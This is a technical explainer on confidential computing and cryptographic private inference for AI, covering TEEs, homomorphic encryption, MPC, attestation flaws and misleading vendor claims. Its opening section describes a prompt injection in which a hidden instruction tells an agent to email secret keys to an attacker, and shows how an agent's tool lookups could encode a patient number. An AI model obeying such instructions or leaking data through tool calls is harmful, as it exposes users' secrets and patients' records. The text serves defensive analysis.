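An AI agent that uses outside tools has to send them information, so some data leaves the TEE by design. CIO Dive (2026) reports that Apple's expansion is partly meant to support such agents. If the hospital's agent looks up drug interactions on a public website, the request contains the patient's medicines, which may be enough to reveal a diagnosis. The website's owner, a fourth party, receives the request in readable form.

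Omega limits this with rules that it enforces outside the agent. A rule can specify which tools an agent may use, restrict what the agent sends them, limit the number of calls or require the user's approval. In one example from Bodea and colleagues, a hidden instruction tells the agent to email a file of secret keys to an attacker. A rule that allows only approved email addresses blocks the message even if the agent tries to follow the instruction.

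Such rules control the format of a request better than the information it carries. If the website accepts any of 1,024 drug names, each lookup can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so three permitted lookups could transmit the nine-digit patient number. Limiting the number of calls reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it as long as the agent chooses what to ask. The hospital can avoid the leak by keeping a copy of the drug database inside the VM, if the database is small enough and its owner agrees.

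The tool's answer also crosses the boundary. Omega checks the identity of tools and other components before an agent uses them, then assumes they behave as expected. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that a trusted computer can show which website data came from but not whether the data is correct. If the website lists the wrong dose, the agent will receive it over an authenticated connection and may copy it into the patient's summary.

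## Trust in hardware compared with trust in cryptography

With cryptography, ordinary processors can compute on a hospital's records without any server holding them in readable form, so the hospital does not have to trust an operator or a chip maker to keep them secret. Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a server compute on data that stays encrypted. Multi-party computation (MPC) splits data between several parties so that none of them can read it alone. Zero-knowledge proofs instead let a server prove to a customer that it ran the right computation.

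### What each approach asks the hospital to believe

Suppose the hospital wants a server to multiply two secret numbers, 3 and 4. In a TEE, the processor multiplies them in plaintext, and the operator should learn only what side channels reveal. This protection holds only if the chip maker's design, manufacturing, keys and firmware are sound and the program has no exploitable bugs.

**Homomorphic encryption.** For a computation *f* and an input *x*, HE guarantees that

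Dec(Eval(*f*, Enc(*x*))) = *f*(*x*)

where Enc encrypts, Dec decrypts and Eval computes on the ciphertext. Without the secret key, nobody should be able to tell an encryption of one input from an encryption of another. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) can do this for any computation of a fixed size.

In a toy version, the hospital chooses a secret number *p* and encrypts a message *m* as

*c* = *m* + 100*r* + *pq*

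where *r* and *q* are random and *r* is small. To decrypt, it divides by *p* and keeps the last two digits of the remainder. With *p* = 100,003, the hospital might encrypt 3 as 500,218 and 4 as 800,128. The server multiplies these without knowing *p*. The product leaves a remainder of 21,112, so the answer is 12.

The random term 100*r* is noise, and it grows with every multiplication. If the server multiplied by the encrypted 4 again, the noise would exceed *p* and the hospital would get 85 instead of 48. Real systems prevent this with a slow step called bootstrapping, which reduces the noise in the ciphertext.

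Most FHE systems for AI use the CKKS scheme. Its security rests on Ring-LWE, the problem of finding a secret from noisy equations with a special algebraic structure. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. A dishonest server could add 50 to the encrypted product, and the hospital would decrypt 62 instead of 12 without noticing. The Confidential Computing Consortium likewise notes that HE in general cannot by itself ensure that the server performed the correct operations.

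FHE removes most of the side channels that affect TEEs. The server has neither the key nor the plaintext, so its memory accesses cannot depend on a record's contents, although it still sees the record's length. The hospital's computer splits the text into tokens and looks them up in the embedding table. The AI company therefore has to give the hospital that table, which is part of the model.

The rest of the weights are also less safe than in a TEE, because the server in Fan and colleagues' design holds them in plaintext. If the AI company rents that server, its operator can copy the model.

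**Multi-party computation (MPC)** guarantees that a group of colluding parties learns nothing beyond its own inputs and outputs, as long as the group stays below an agreed size. Suppose a hospital wants two servers to add 3 and 4 without seeing either number, and all sums are reduced to their remainder after division by 100. The hospital splits 3 into 58 and 45, and 4 into 91 and 13, then gives each server one share of each number. Each share is random on its own, so it reveals nothing about the number. Each server adds its two shares, and the results are 49 and 58. These sum to 107, which leaves a remainder of 7.

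Multiplication requires the servers to communicate. They hold shares of two random numbers *a* and *b* and of the product *ab*, all prepared in advance. They reveal *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*, then compute shares of

*xy* = *ab* + *db* + *ea* + *de*

With *a* = 7 and *b* = 9, the servers see only *d* = −4 and *e* = −5. The formula gives 63 − 36 − 35 + 20 = 12.

If the two servers pool their shares, they can read everything, so renting both from one operator would remove this protection. The hospital can avoid this risk by acting as one of the two parties, with the AI company as the other. MPC can then hide the weights from the hospital and the records from the AI company, but the two must exchange data throughout the computation. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, found that most systems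 of this kind also rely on every party following the protocol. Protecting against parties that cheat requires considerably more computation and communication.

A zero-knowledge proof shows a customer that a server's result is correct and reveals nothing else. The server has only a negligible chance of convincing the customer of a false result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that people in the blockchain industry often use the term for any short proof of a computation, even one that may reveal more.

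Verifying a result can take less computation than producing it, as a simple check of matrix multiplication shows. Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A server claims that *AB* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The customer picks a random vector, say (1, 3), and multiplies it by *B* and then by *A*, which gives (85, 193). Multiplying the claimed product by (1, 3) gives the same result. If the server had changed the 50 to 51, the second number would have been 196 instead of 193. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

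Here the customer has to see both matrices. In a zero-knowledge version, the AI company would publish a commitment to its weights (a short value that fixes them without revealing them) and prove that each answer was computed with those weights. But whoever runs the model and produces the proof normally needs the records in plaintext, so the hospital could verify that the answer came from the right model, but the AI company would still see the patient's diagnosis.

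### What private inference costs in 2026

Published speeds are hard to compare. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems that use HE, MPC or both to run transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable, because the papers differ in what they protect, what they time and how much preparation they leave out. The largest model any of the systems had run under conventional assumptions had 13 billion parameters.

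*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. It also ran BERT-Base, a much smaller model suited to tasks such as classifying text. *MOAI* (2026) also tested BERT under FHE, and *EncFormer* (2026) combines FHE with MPC.

| System | Technique | Model | Hardware | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
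| You and colleagues | FHE | Llama-3-8B, 128 private tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds | Reading one prompt |
| You and colleagues | FHE | Llama-3-8B, 128 private tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds | Reading one prompt |
| Fan and colleagues | FHE | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 seconds | The server's work on one prompt |
| You and colleagues | FHE | BERT-Base | One H100 | 15.0 seconds | One input |
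| You and colleagues | FHE | BERT-Base | Eight H100s | 4.94 seconds | One input |
| *MOAI* | FHE | BERT, up to 128 tokens | GPU | 2.36 minutes | Average over 256 inputs |
| *EncFormer* | FHE and MPC | BERT-Base | GPU | About 135 seconds | One run, calculated from its reported slowdown |

MOAI's average is a poor guide to how long one customer waits, because the batch takes about 10 hours if all 256 inputs finish together. The two Llama results look more alike, but Fan and colleagues used their own method and left out the client's work, while You and colleagues adapted another group's method and added two public tokens to the prompt.

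MPC times also depend on the network. *FuseFSS* (2026), a two-server system, reports the time to prepare keys separately from the time to answer, and projects its speed for network delays of 0.5 and 4 milliseconds. With those delays, a protocol that needed 1,000 sequential exchanges would spend 0.5 or 4 seconds waiting on the network.

In EncFormer's tests, unprotected BERT-Base took about 4.5 milliseconds on an A100 GPU. The cryptographic method of You and colleagues took 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU, or roughly 5,500 times as long if the inputs were similar. A TEE adds far less delay. Even the 40 per cent loss of throughput that Asad and Grunseid measured with stock software would raise 4.5 milliseconds to only about 7.5, if that loss applied to a single request.

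Proof times would not belong in this table because they measure the overhead of proving that an answer is correct, not of keeping the input secret.

The Llama times cover only reading the prompt. Writing a summary takes another pass through the model for every token. *Cachemir* (2026) speeds this up under FHE by storing earlier results in encrypted form, similar to the KV cache in ordinary language models. But Das and colleagues project that private inference on a 70-billion-parameter model would still take minutes to hours per token. At one minute per token, a 500-token summary would take more than eight hours.

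Cryptography is therefore too slow for the hospital's summaries, but not for every medical use. A BERT-sized model that sorts referral letters by urgency could answer in 5 to 15 seconds under FHE, without revealing the letters to any server. FHE is also rapidly getting faster. On an A100, You et al. used better software to run an existing BERT method 24.5 times faster than its developers had reported.

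### Sudden breaks and recorded ciphertext

A hardware break can come without warning and be cheap to repeat. The parts for DDRop, for example, cost $159. However, the attacker usually has to act while the data is in use. An interposer fitted today cannot recover a record that a TEE processed and erased last year.

With FHE, the operator must receive the encrypted records and can keep copies. If someone breaks the encryption in 10 years, those copies become readable, and new software cannot protect them. This matters for medical records, which stay sensitive for decades.

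In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind this kind of encryption. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that the affected problems include some versions of Ring-LWE. The algorithm's running time grows roughly as

*n*^O(log *n*)

where *n*, the ring degree, measures the size of the algebraic structure. Doubling *n* from 65,536 would square a cost of the form 2^*n*, but it would raise *n*^(log₂ *n*) only from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁸⁹. Making the structure larger therefore adds much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

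These growth rates don't give the number of operations an attack would need. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest current standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and reports that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. Just before the paper's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, but that there was no imminent danger.

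The attack may threaten FHE more than it threatens the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024, far below the sizes at which the attack gives an advantage. You et al. use a degree of 65,536 for FHE. This doesn't by itself show that FHE is vulnerable, since other parameters also strongly affect how much computation an attack needs, but it gives FHE designers a reason to recalculate their safety margins. They could switch to lattices without the special structure, but computation would be slower, because that structure lets one ciphertext hold 32,768 numbers in systems such as Cachemir.

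A TEE does not avoid these risks, because the hospital still sends its records over an encrypted connection. Someone who records the encrypted traffic and later breaks the key exchange can read the records, no matter how secure the hardware was. The same applies to MPC if an eavesdropper records the connections to both servers.

Attestation also depends on digital signatures, so a mathematical break in the signature scheme could let an attacker forge reports without stealing a key from a chip. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the US post-quantum standards are not affected.

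A broken signature scheme endangers future attestation checks but does not reveal old records. Ryan gives a similar reason for replacing vulnerable encryption before vulnerable signatures. But signatures built into hardware may be harder to replace. The Consortium says developers can replace ciphers in a TEE's software and firmware, but replacing them in hardware is generally impractical.

### The Consortium's comparison table

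The Consortium's technical analysis compares a typical TEE with typical homomorphic encryption. The table below gives five of its eight rows and the main difficulty in each.

| Property | TEE | HE | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data confidentiality | Yes | Yes | The two answers rest on different assumptions |
| Data integrity | Yes | Yes, subject to code integrity | The next row says that HE lacks code integrity |
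| Code integrity | Yes | No | Fair for HE alone, but a proof can supply it |
| Code confidentiality | Yes, with possible extra work | No | The answer depends on whether the code must be hidden from the customer or from the operator |
| Attestability | Yes | No | HE does not need attestation to keep data secret |

The Confidential Computing Consortium's comparison of trusted execution environments (TEEs) and homomorphic encryption (HE) has no threat model, so it gives both the same "Yes" for confidentiality. Elsewhere in the document, the Consortium says that a TEE's confidentiality depends on there being no exploitable side channels. With HE, the server has no plaintext to leak. This difference is the main reason to choose HE, and the comparison omits it.

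A "No" can also mislead, because the technique may not need the property in question. The hospital needs attestation before it sends readable records to a TEE, but it can keep its records secret from an FHE server without knowing what software the server runs. It still needs some assurance if it wants to rely on the server's answer.

HE still requires some trust in hardware, because the hospital's own computer holds the secret key and the plaintext, and malware there would expose both. The Consortium is also right that HE alone cannot prove which computation took place, and its rating of "Low" for HE's speed agrees with the 2026 measurements. But its comparison leaves out zero-knowledge proofs and has no column for MPC, so readers cannot learn from it how other cryptography might fill HE's gaps.

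### Which assumptions a combination removes

Combining techniques improves security only if an attacker has to defeat both. EncFormer uses homomorphic encryption (HE) for some steps and secure multi-party computation (MPC) for others, which makes inference faster. However, a failure of either could expose data, so security still depends on the assumptions behind both.

The hospital could run HE inside a TEE by encrypting its records homomorphically and sending them to the TEE over an ordinary encrypted connection. An operator who broke into the TEE would see the records only as ciphertext. The TEE would also hide the weights from the operator and show which program was running, which HE cannot do. An eavesdropper would have to break the connection's encryption as well as the HE scheme. If the two rest on related lattice problems, though, one discovery might break both, and CIRG recommends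 combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

MPC could run between two TEEs from different chip makers, hosted by different operators. Even if the operators colluded, they would have to break both TEEs to combine the shares. If each TEE had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance that both failed that year would be 0.25 per cent. The failures are unlikely to be independent, since TEE.fail describes attacks on both Intel and AMD processors that used similar equipment.

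| Combination | What would expose the records | What would allow a wrong answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HE with MPC | A failure of either | A party that departs from the protocol | Computation and communication |
| HE inside a TEE | Failures of both | A failure of the TEE | HE computation |
| MPC between two TEEs | Failures of both TEEs | A failure of either TEE, unless the protocol detects cheating | Communication |
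| TEE with a zero-knowledge proof | A failure of the TEE | A failure of the proof system | Generating the proof |

The last combination would protect the hospital from false answers even if someone had stolen an attestation key. It would not protect the records, because a server can prove that it computed a summary correctly and still keep a copy of the patient's file.

All four designs are slower than a TEE alone. Chip makers could improve security with less overhead by signing each attestation report with two unrelated signature schemes, provided customers required both signatures. A mathematical break of one scheme would then not be enough to forge a report, although an attacker who extracted both keys from a chip could still forge one.

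## Common misreadings of what confidential computing guarantees

Customers usually learn about confidential computing from product announcements, which rarely mention the assumptions behind it. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that many companies using TEEs give wrong, misleading or unclear descriptions of the protection, and that chip makers do not prominently state what it excludes. It quotes HD Moore, head of the security company runZero, who says cloud customers find it hard to know what they are getting. A company's technical documents often describe the protection accurately even when its announcements do not.

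### "The data is always encrypted"

Even careful authors use this shorthand. ANSSI describes confidential computing as "encrypting data in-use", although the processor works on plaintext.

WhatsApp's AI service has the same gap between principle and detail. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) requires that data "always be encrypted end-to-end" between the user's device and the service, which describes data travelling over the network. The paper also states that the GPU's own memory and the NVLink connections between Hopper GPUs are unencrypted. Meta relies partly on the speed of these connections and on the lack of commercial equipment for recording NVLink traffic. That is a weak safeguard in the long run, since the TEE.fail researchers built their own recording equipment from second-hand parts.

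Web search is a larger exception. When the model needs current information, it writes a search query based on the user's prompt and conversation. The query leaves the TEE in plaintext and goes through Meta's ordinary servers to a search company. Meta allows up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, so one prompt can release up to 500 characters based on a private conversation. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries, shows the user each one, and lets users turn web search off. But a query that names a rare disease and a small town could still identify a patient.

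A supplier could accurately tell the hospital: "Your data is encrypted on the network and in main memory, but the processors work on it in plaintext, and we don't protect anything the model sends to an outside tool."

### "The cloud provider cannot access it"

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) says that "no one except the user's device or the selected TEEs can decrypt the request." The threat model in Meta's white paper is narrower. It treats malicious insiders and malicious suppliers as separate attackers and puts collusion with the hardware vendors out of scope. It accepts that physical attacks might defeat the TEE and lists data-centre security among the defences. The guards who provide that security work for Meta, so they offer little protection if Meta itself is the attacker.

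ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against "a hostile administrator performing targeted, active attacks", because there are too many known vulnerabilities to guard against. Yet, according to ANSSI, commercial providers often claim that a confidential workload is as safe on their servers as on the customer's own. An administrator who injects interrupts, single-steps the VM or fits a device to the memory bus may get much more than the ciphertext they would get by simply copying the VM's memory. ANSSI advises customers who fear such attacks to switch to a provider they trust or use dedicated hardware in a building they control.

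Confidential computing can still be useful to customers who follow this advice, even though they adopt it to avoid trusting the provider. A hospital can trust a company's intentions without trusting all the company's employees or assuming that no intruder will ever get into its systems. ANSSI recommends the technology as an additional defence in that situation.

Trail of Bits is more optimistic than ANSSI. After reviewing WhatsApp's service, it concluded that TEEs can support private AI features if developers pay rigorous attention to detail, and that the problems it found were not fundamental flaws in the TEE model. The two judgements are compatible because Trail of Bits considered whether a company can build a system that prevents its own access to user data if it wants to, while ANSSI considered whether the technology can stop a provider that is determined to gain access.

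Customers who supply their own encryption keys ("bring your own key") still have to trust the provider, because the provider's key service uses those keys. A hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys) could check a VM's attestation before releasing a key, but ANSSI knew of none on the market that did this in October 2025. Customers can avoid relying on the provider's key service by using one outside the provider's control, but if that service fails, the whole system could stop.

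An accurate version of the claim would be, "Our staff cannot read your data with ordinary administrative tools, but the technology may not stop us if we attack our own machines."

### "Turning it on is enough"

The Confidential Computing Consortium describes its first level of adoption as "Hardware-backed protection with minimal operational change." It says this level instantly improves security, but that without attestation it "does not meet the definition of Confidential Computing."

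At this level, the operator could start the AI company's server as an ordinary VM, or on a processor with outdated firmware, and the records would still arrive.

| Level | What the organisation adds | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confidential VM | Nothing, because there is no check |
| 2 | Attestation before the release of keys or data | An approved VM image started on genuine hardware |
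| 3 | Measurement of the application, and no interactive logins | The approved application started in that VM |

The second level still leaves gaps because many VMs can have the same measurement. In a Kubernetes cluster, for example, the worker VMs may be identical until they receive their tasks. A key service that checks only the VM image cannot tell a worker that will summarise records from one that will run something else. The Consortium therefore says organisations should treat the third level, which many would consider advanced, as the baseline.

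An attestation check also has to use the right evidence. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's client read the firmware's patch level from the attestation report instead of from AMD's signed certificate, so compromised old firmware could have reported that it was up to date. Meta changed the client to check the certificate.

Even at the third level, the Consortium overstates the guarantee when it says competitors can pool data with "cryptographic assurances that no data can be exfiltrated." It says in its own list of limitations that attestation will not detect a successful exploit after launch.

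Customers who cannot do all this should still turn the feature on. ANSSI calls it a net benefit in most cases because it makes some attacks harder, including side-channel attacks by other tenants and direct memory reads by administrators. If the customer trusts the host, checking the system logs is enough to confirm that the feature is active. If the host may attack, ANSSI requires full attestation before any secret is released.

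Turning on confidential computing adds a layer of defence, but you can rely on it to protect against the host only if your keys and data stay locked until attestation succeeds.

### "Attestation proves I am talking to that machine"

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web connections. Ordinarily, the server presents a certificate that ties its name to a public key, and signs part of the opening handshake with the matching private key. Attested TLS adds evidence from a TEE, often inside a self-signed certificate. The client then learns what software the server runs, but may no longer learn whose server it is.

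*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that attested TLS protocols did not verify the server's identity. An attacker on the network could therefore divert a connection to any TEE, anywhere, that runs the same software. The hospital's client would see the right measurement and a valid signature, but the attacker might have physical access to the machine. One compromised TEE could endanger every connection that accepts its evidence. *TEE Anchor* considers diversion a threat only if it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible, and proposes checking which organisation owns the machine.

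A second attack, called a relay, works even if the client checks for diversion. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols, to test seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and all seven failed.

| Method | What the evidence contains | Where it was used |
|---|---|---|
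| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | An earlier version of Meta's service |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce | No product listed |
| 3 | A value that TLS derives early in the handshake | No product listed |
| 4 | The server's public key | No product listed |
| 5 | Methods 2 and 3 together | No product listed |
| 6 | Methods 2 and 4 together | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project and Meta's updated design |
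| 7 | Methods 2, 3 and 4 together | A draft internet standard |

In method 6, the TEE's report contains a hash of the server's public key *pk* and the client's nonce *n*:

H(*pk* ‖ *n*)

TLS derives its encryption keys from a separate Diffie-Hellman exchange. The client picks a secret *x* and sends *g*^*x*, the server picks *y* and sends *g*^*y*, and both can then compute *g*^(*xy*). The attack goes like this:

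1. The hospital's client sends *n* and *g*^*x*. The attacker intercepts them and forwards the nonce to a genuine TEE.
2. The TEE creates a new key pair and returns a report containing H(*pk* ‖ *n*).
3. The attacker extracts the matching private key from the TEE. They send the client the genuine report with their own value *g*^*z*, and sign the handshake with the stolen key.
4. The client finds the right software, the right nonce and a valid signature. It encrypts the records with keys derived from *g*^(*xz*), which the attacker can also compute.

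The attack succeeds because the hash includes neither *g*^*x* nor *g*^*z*, so the same report is valid for either connection. If the evidence contains only a nonce, the attacker doesn't need to steal a key. They can forward the nonce to a genuine AI agent and present the agent's evidence as their own (Sardar, 2026).

*CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US National Vulnerability Database's record of the flaw in Cocos AI, says that to steal the key, the attacker needs physical access, a side channel or an attack on the processor's speculative execution. Cocos AI also creates a new key for every connection, so the attacker would have to extract it during the handshake. This would be difficult on a well-guarded server, but an attacker who can also divert the connection could choose a machine where extracting the key is easier.

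An attacker might also exploit weak random numbers. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make a random-number instruction return insufficiently random values while reporting success. If a VM used such values to create its TLS key, an attacker might be able to guess the key. Sardar and colleagues do not claim this has happened in any of the affected products.

The first vendor learned of the relay flaw in October 2025. The National Vulnerability Database lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on both AMD and Intel processors, with no patch available when it published the record in March 2026. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accepted the finding on behalf of Cocos AI, but argued that the firmware and software checks still had value and that an attacker must first break the TEE's isolation. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina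 and Miladinovic later announced a redesign that ties the attestation evidence to the connection's handshake keys.

Other developers have abandoned this type of attestation. The Consortium project closed its code repository in July 2026, and the company Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September. That month, Sardar and colleagues reported that Contrast and Meta's service were still vulnerable. They also list two critical advisories that Cocos AI published in August. One concerns software that could accept evidence from AMD processors even if it lacked the binding value.

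Meta's fix for one attack on WhatsApp's service left another open. Trail of Bits found that the service's reports originally contained no random value from the client. An attacker who compromised one TEE could save its report and keys, then impersonate the service indefinitely from anywhere. Meta added the client's TLS nonce, which stops the reuse of old reports but not the live forwarding of new ones. Trail of Bits had recommended using a value derived from the handshake. The October 2026 version of the Meta white paper still describes evidence built from a public key and a nonce.

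Comparing severity scores is a limited way to judge which parts of confidential computing are weakest. Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links, partly because the relay flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity while BadRAM scores 5.3. But TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from fully patched machines, has no score. And when the attestation evidence includes the server's key, a relay attacker must first steal that key through another attack.

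They recommend attestation after the handshake. The client first sets up the encrypted connection, then requests evidence tied to that connection's keys, and sends no records until the evidence passes. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead keeps attestation tied to the handshake, but puts the server's Diffie-Hellman value *Y* = *g*^*y* into the evidence:

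*b* = H(Encode(server role, group, *Y*))

An attacker who forwards this evidence must also forward *Y*, and cannot compute the session key without *y*. The design relies on the VM's kernel to confirm that *Y* belongs to a live connection inside the VM. Sardar and colleagues argue more generally that the evidence must depend on a secret shared by both ends, and *Y* is not such a secret.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026), who works for Anjuna, proposes attesting the TEE before any session exists and then giving it a secret that authenticates later connections. Anjuna sells this approach. Van Lare says this makes diversion impossible because an impostor machine would fail attestation. But the other machine in a diversion attack can be a genuine TEE running the approved software, which would pass. To prevent diversion, the secret's owner would also have to check which machine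 is asking for it.

The hospital can rely on attestation to show that a genuine TEE somewhere started the approved software. To know that it is connected to that TEE, the hospital needs evidence tied to the connection's keys. To know whose machine it is, the hospital needs a separate check of the machine's identity.

### "A confidential service is one I can verify"

Cloud providers also sell "confidential services", such as databases that they say run in enclaves or confidential VMs. ANSSI warns customers not to confuse these services with confidential computing. The provider controls the whole service and shares it between customers, and ANSSI says a user can never meaningfully attest it. Customers should therefore be as cautious with a confidential service as with the ordinary version. The provider's use of TEEs is still good practice, because it may limit the damage from an intruder.

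"Never" is too strong for some services outside this category. The blog Unmitigated Risk, which is otherwise very critical of attestation in practice, praises Signal's use of SGX to find a user's contacts without exposing them to Signal's servers. It also praises Apple's Private Cloud Compute, where users' devices connect only to machines whose measurements appear in a public log.

Meta's service is a partial example. WhatsApp's client automatically checks the TEE's evidence and the log entries, and users can export a report of what they sent and which software processed it. But according to its white paper, Meta offers the software only to "eligible researchers" and keeps the models and system prompts private. The public log also lacks the linked hashes that many transparency logs use to make later changes detectable. An ordinary user can therefore confirm that Meta registered the software,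 but has to rely on researchers to find out what it does.

Independent certification could help, but ANSSI reported in October 2025 that none of the main platforms had been through a Common Criteria evaluation, an internationally recognised security assessment. No Common Criteria profile yet covered this kind of remote execution.

Users can verify a confidential computing service only if their own client checks its attestation evidence and independent experts can inspect the measured software.

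### "It settles data sovereignty"

ANSSI says confidential computing is not sufficient to meet section 19.6 of its certification scheme, SecNumCloud, which concerns protection from non-European law. Under that scheme, it still matters which country's laws a foreign cloud provider has to obey, even if the provider cannot read a hospital's records.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, takes a similar view. Sardar and colleagues quote BSI spokesperson Carina Hilt as saying that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty." Hilt adds that customers who use it still depend on other services, such as those that manage identities and keys.

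Sovereignty depends on who can shut off a service and who makes its hardware, as well as on who can read the data. A foreign government could order a cloud operator to close a hospital's account, and encryption would not keep the service running. Intel and NVIDIA, both American companies, make the processors in the AI company's server and vouch for the attestation keys. A French hospital that switched to a French operator using the same hardware would reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies but not on foreign chip makers.

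Confidential computing can make it harder for a foreign provider to read a customer's data, but the customer still depends on that provider, its government and the chip makers.

### "It has been broken, so it is worthless"

News of an attack can lead to the opposite mistake. Headlines about the attested TLS research called confidential computing's "core trust mechanism" broken and suggested that a fix might not exist. Van Lare's objection to these headlines is largely fair. The research found a flaw in how certain protocols use attestation evidence, but did not show that an outsider can read a TEE's memory or forge its reports.

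Customers should ask what each attack requires. An interposer, for example, does not help a criminal working from another country with an administrator's stolen password. That criminal would still find only ciphertext in the memory of the hospital's VM. Software attacks on the processor are more worrying because they can work remotely, but many stop working once the operator installs the firmware fix.

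ANSSI notes that researchers have regularly defeated confidential computing protections over the past ten years and says nobody should trust them fully. It still considers them a good extra defence against cold-boot attacks, memory leaks and malware with high privileges. It recommends that providers prepare to install firmware fixes quickly, and that customers check the firmware version in attestation reports and plan how to detect a breach. It also advises customers to weigh the benefit against the development cost, which is low for switching on a confidential VM and high for attesting every part of it.

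After the next attack is published, the hospital could fairly say that this protection fails against anyone who can carry out the attack on its server, but may still work against everyone else.
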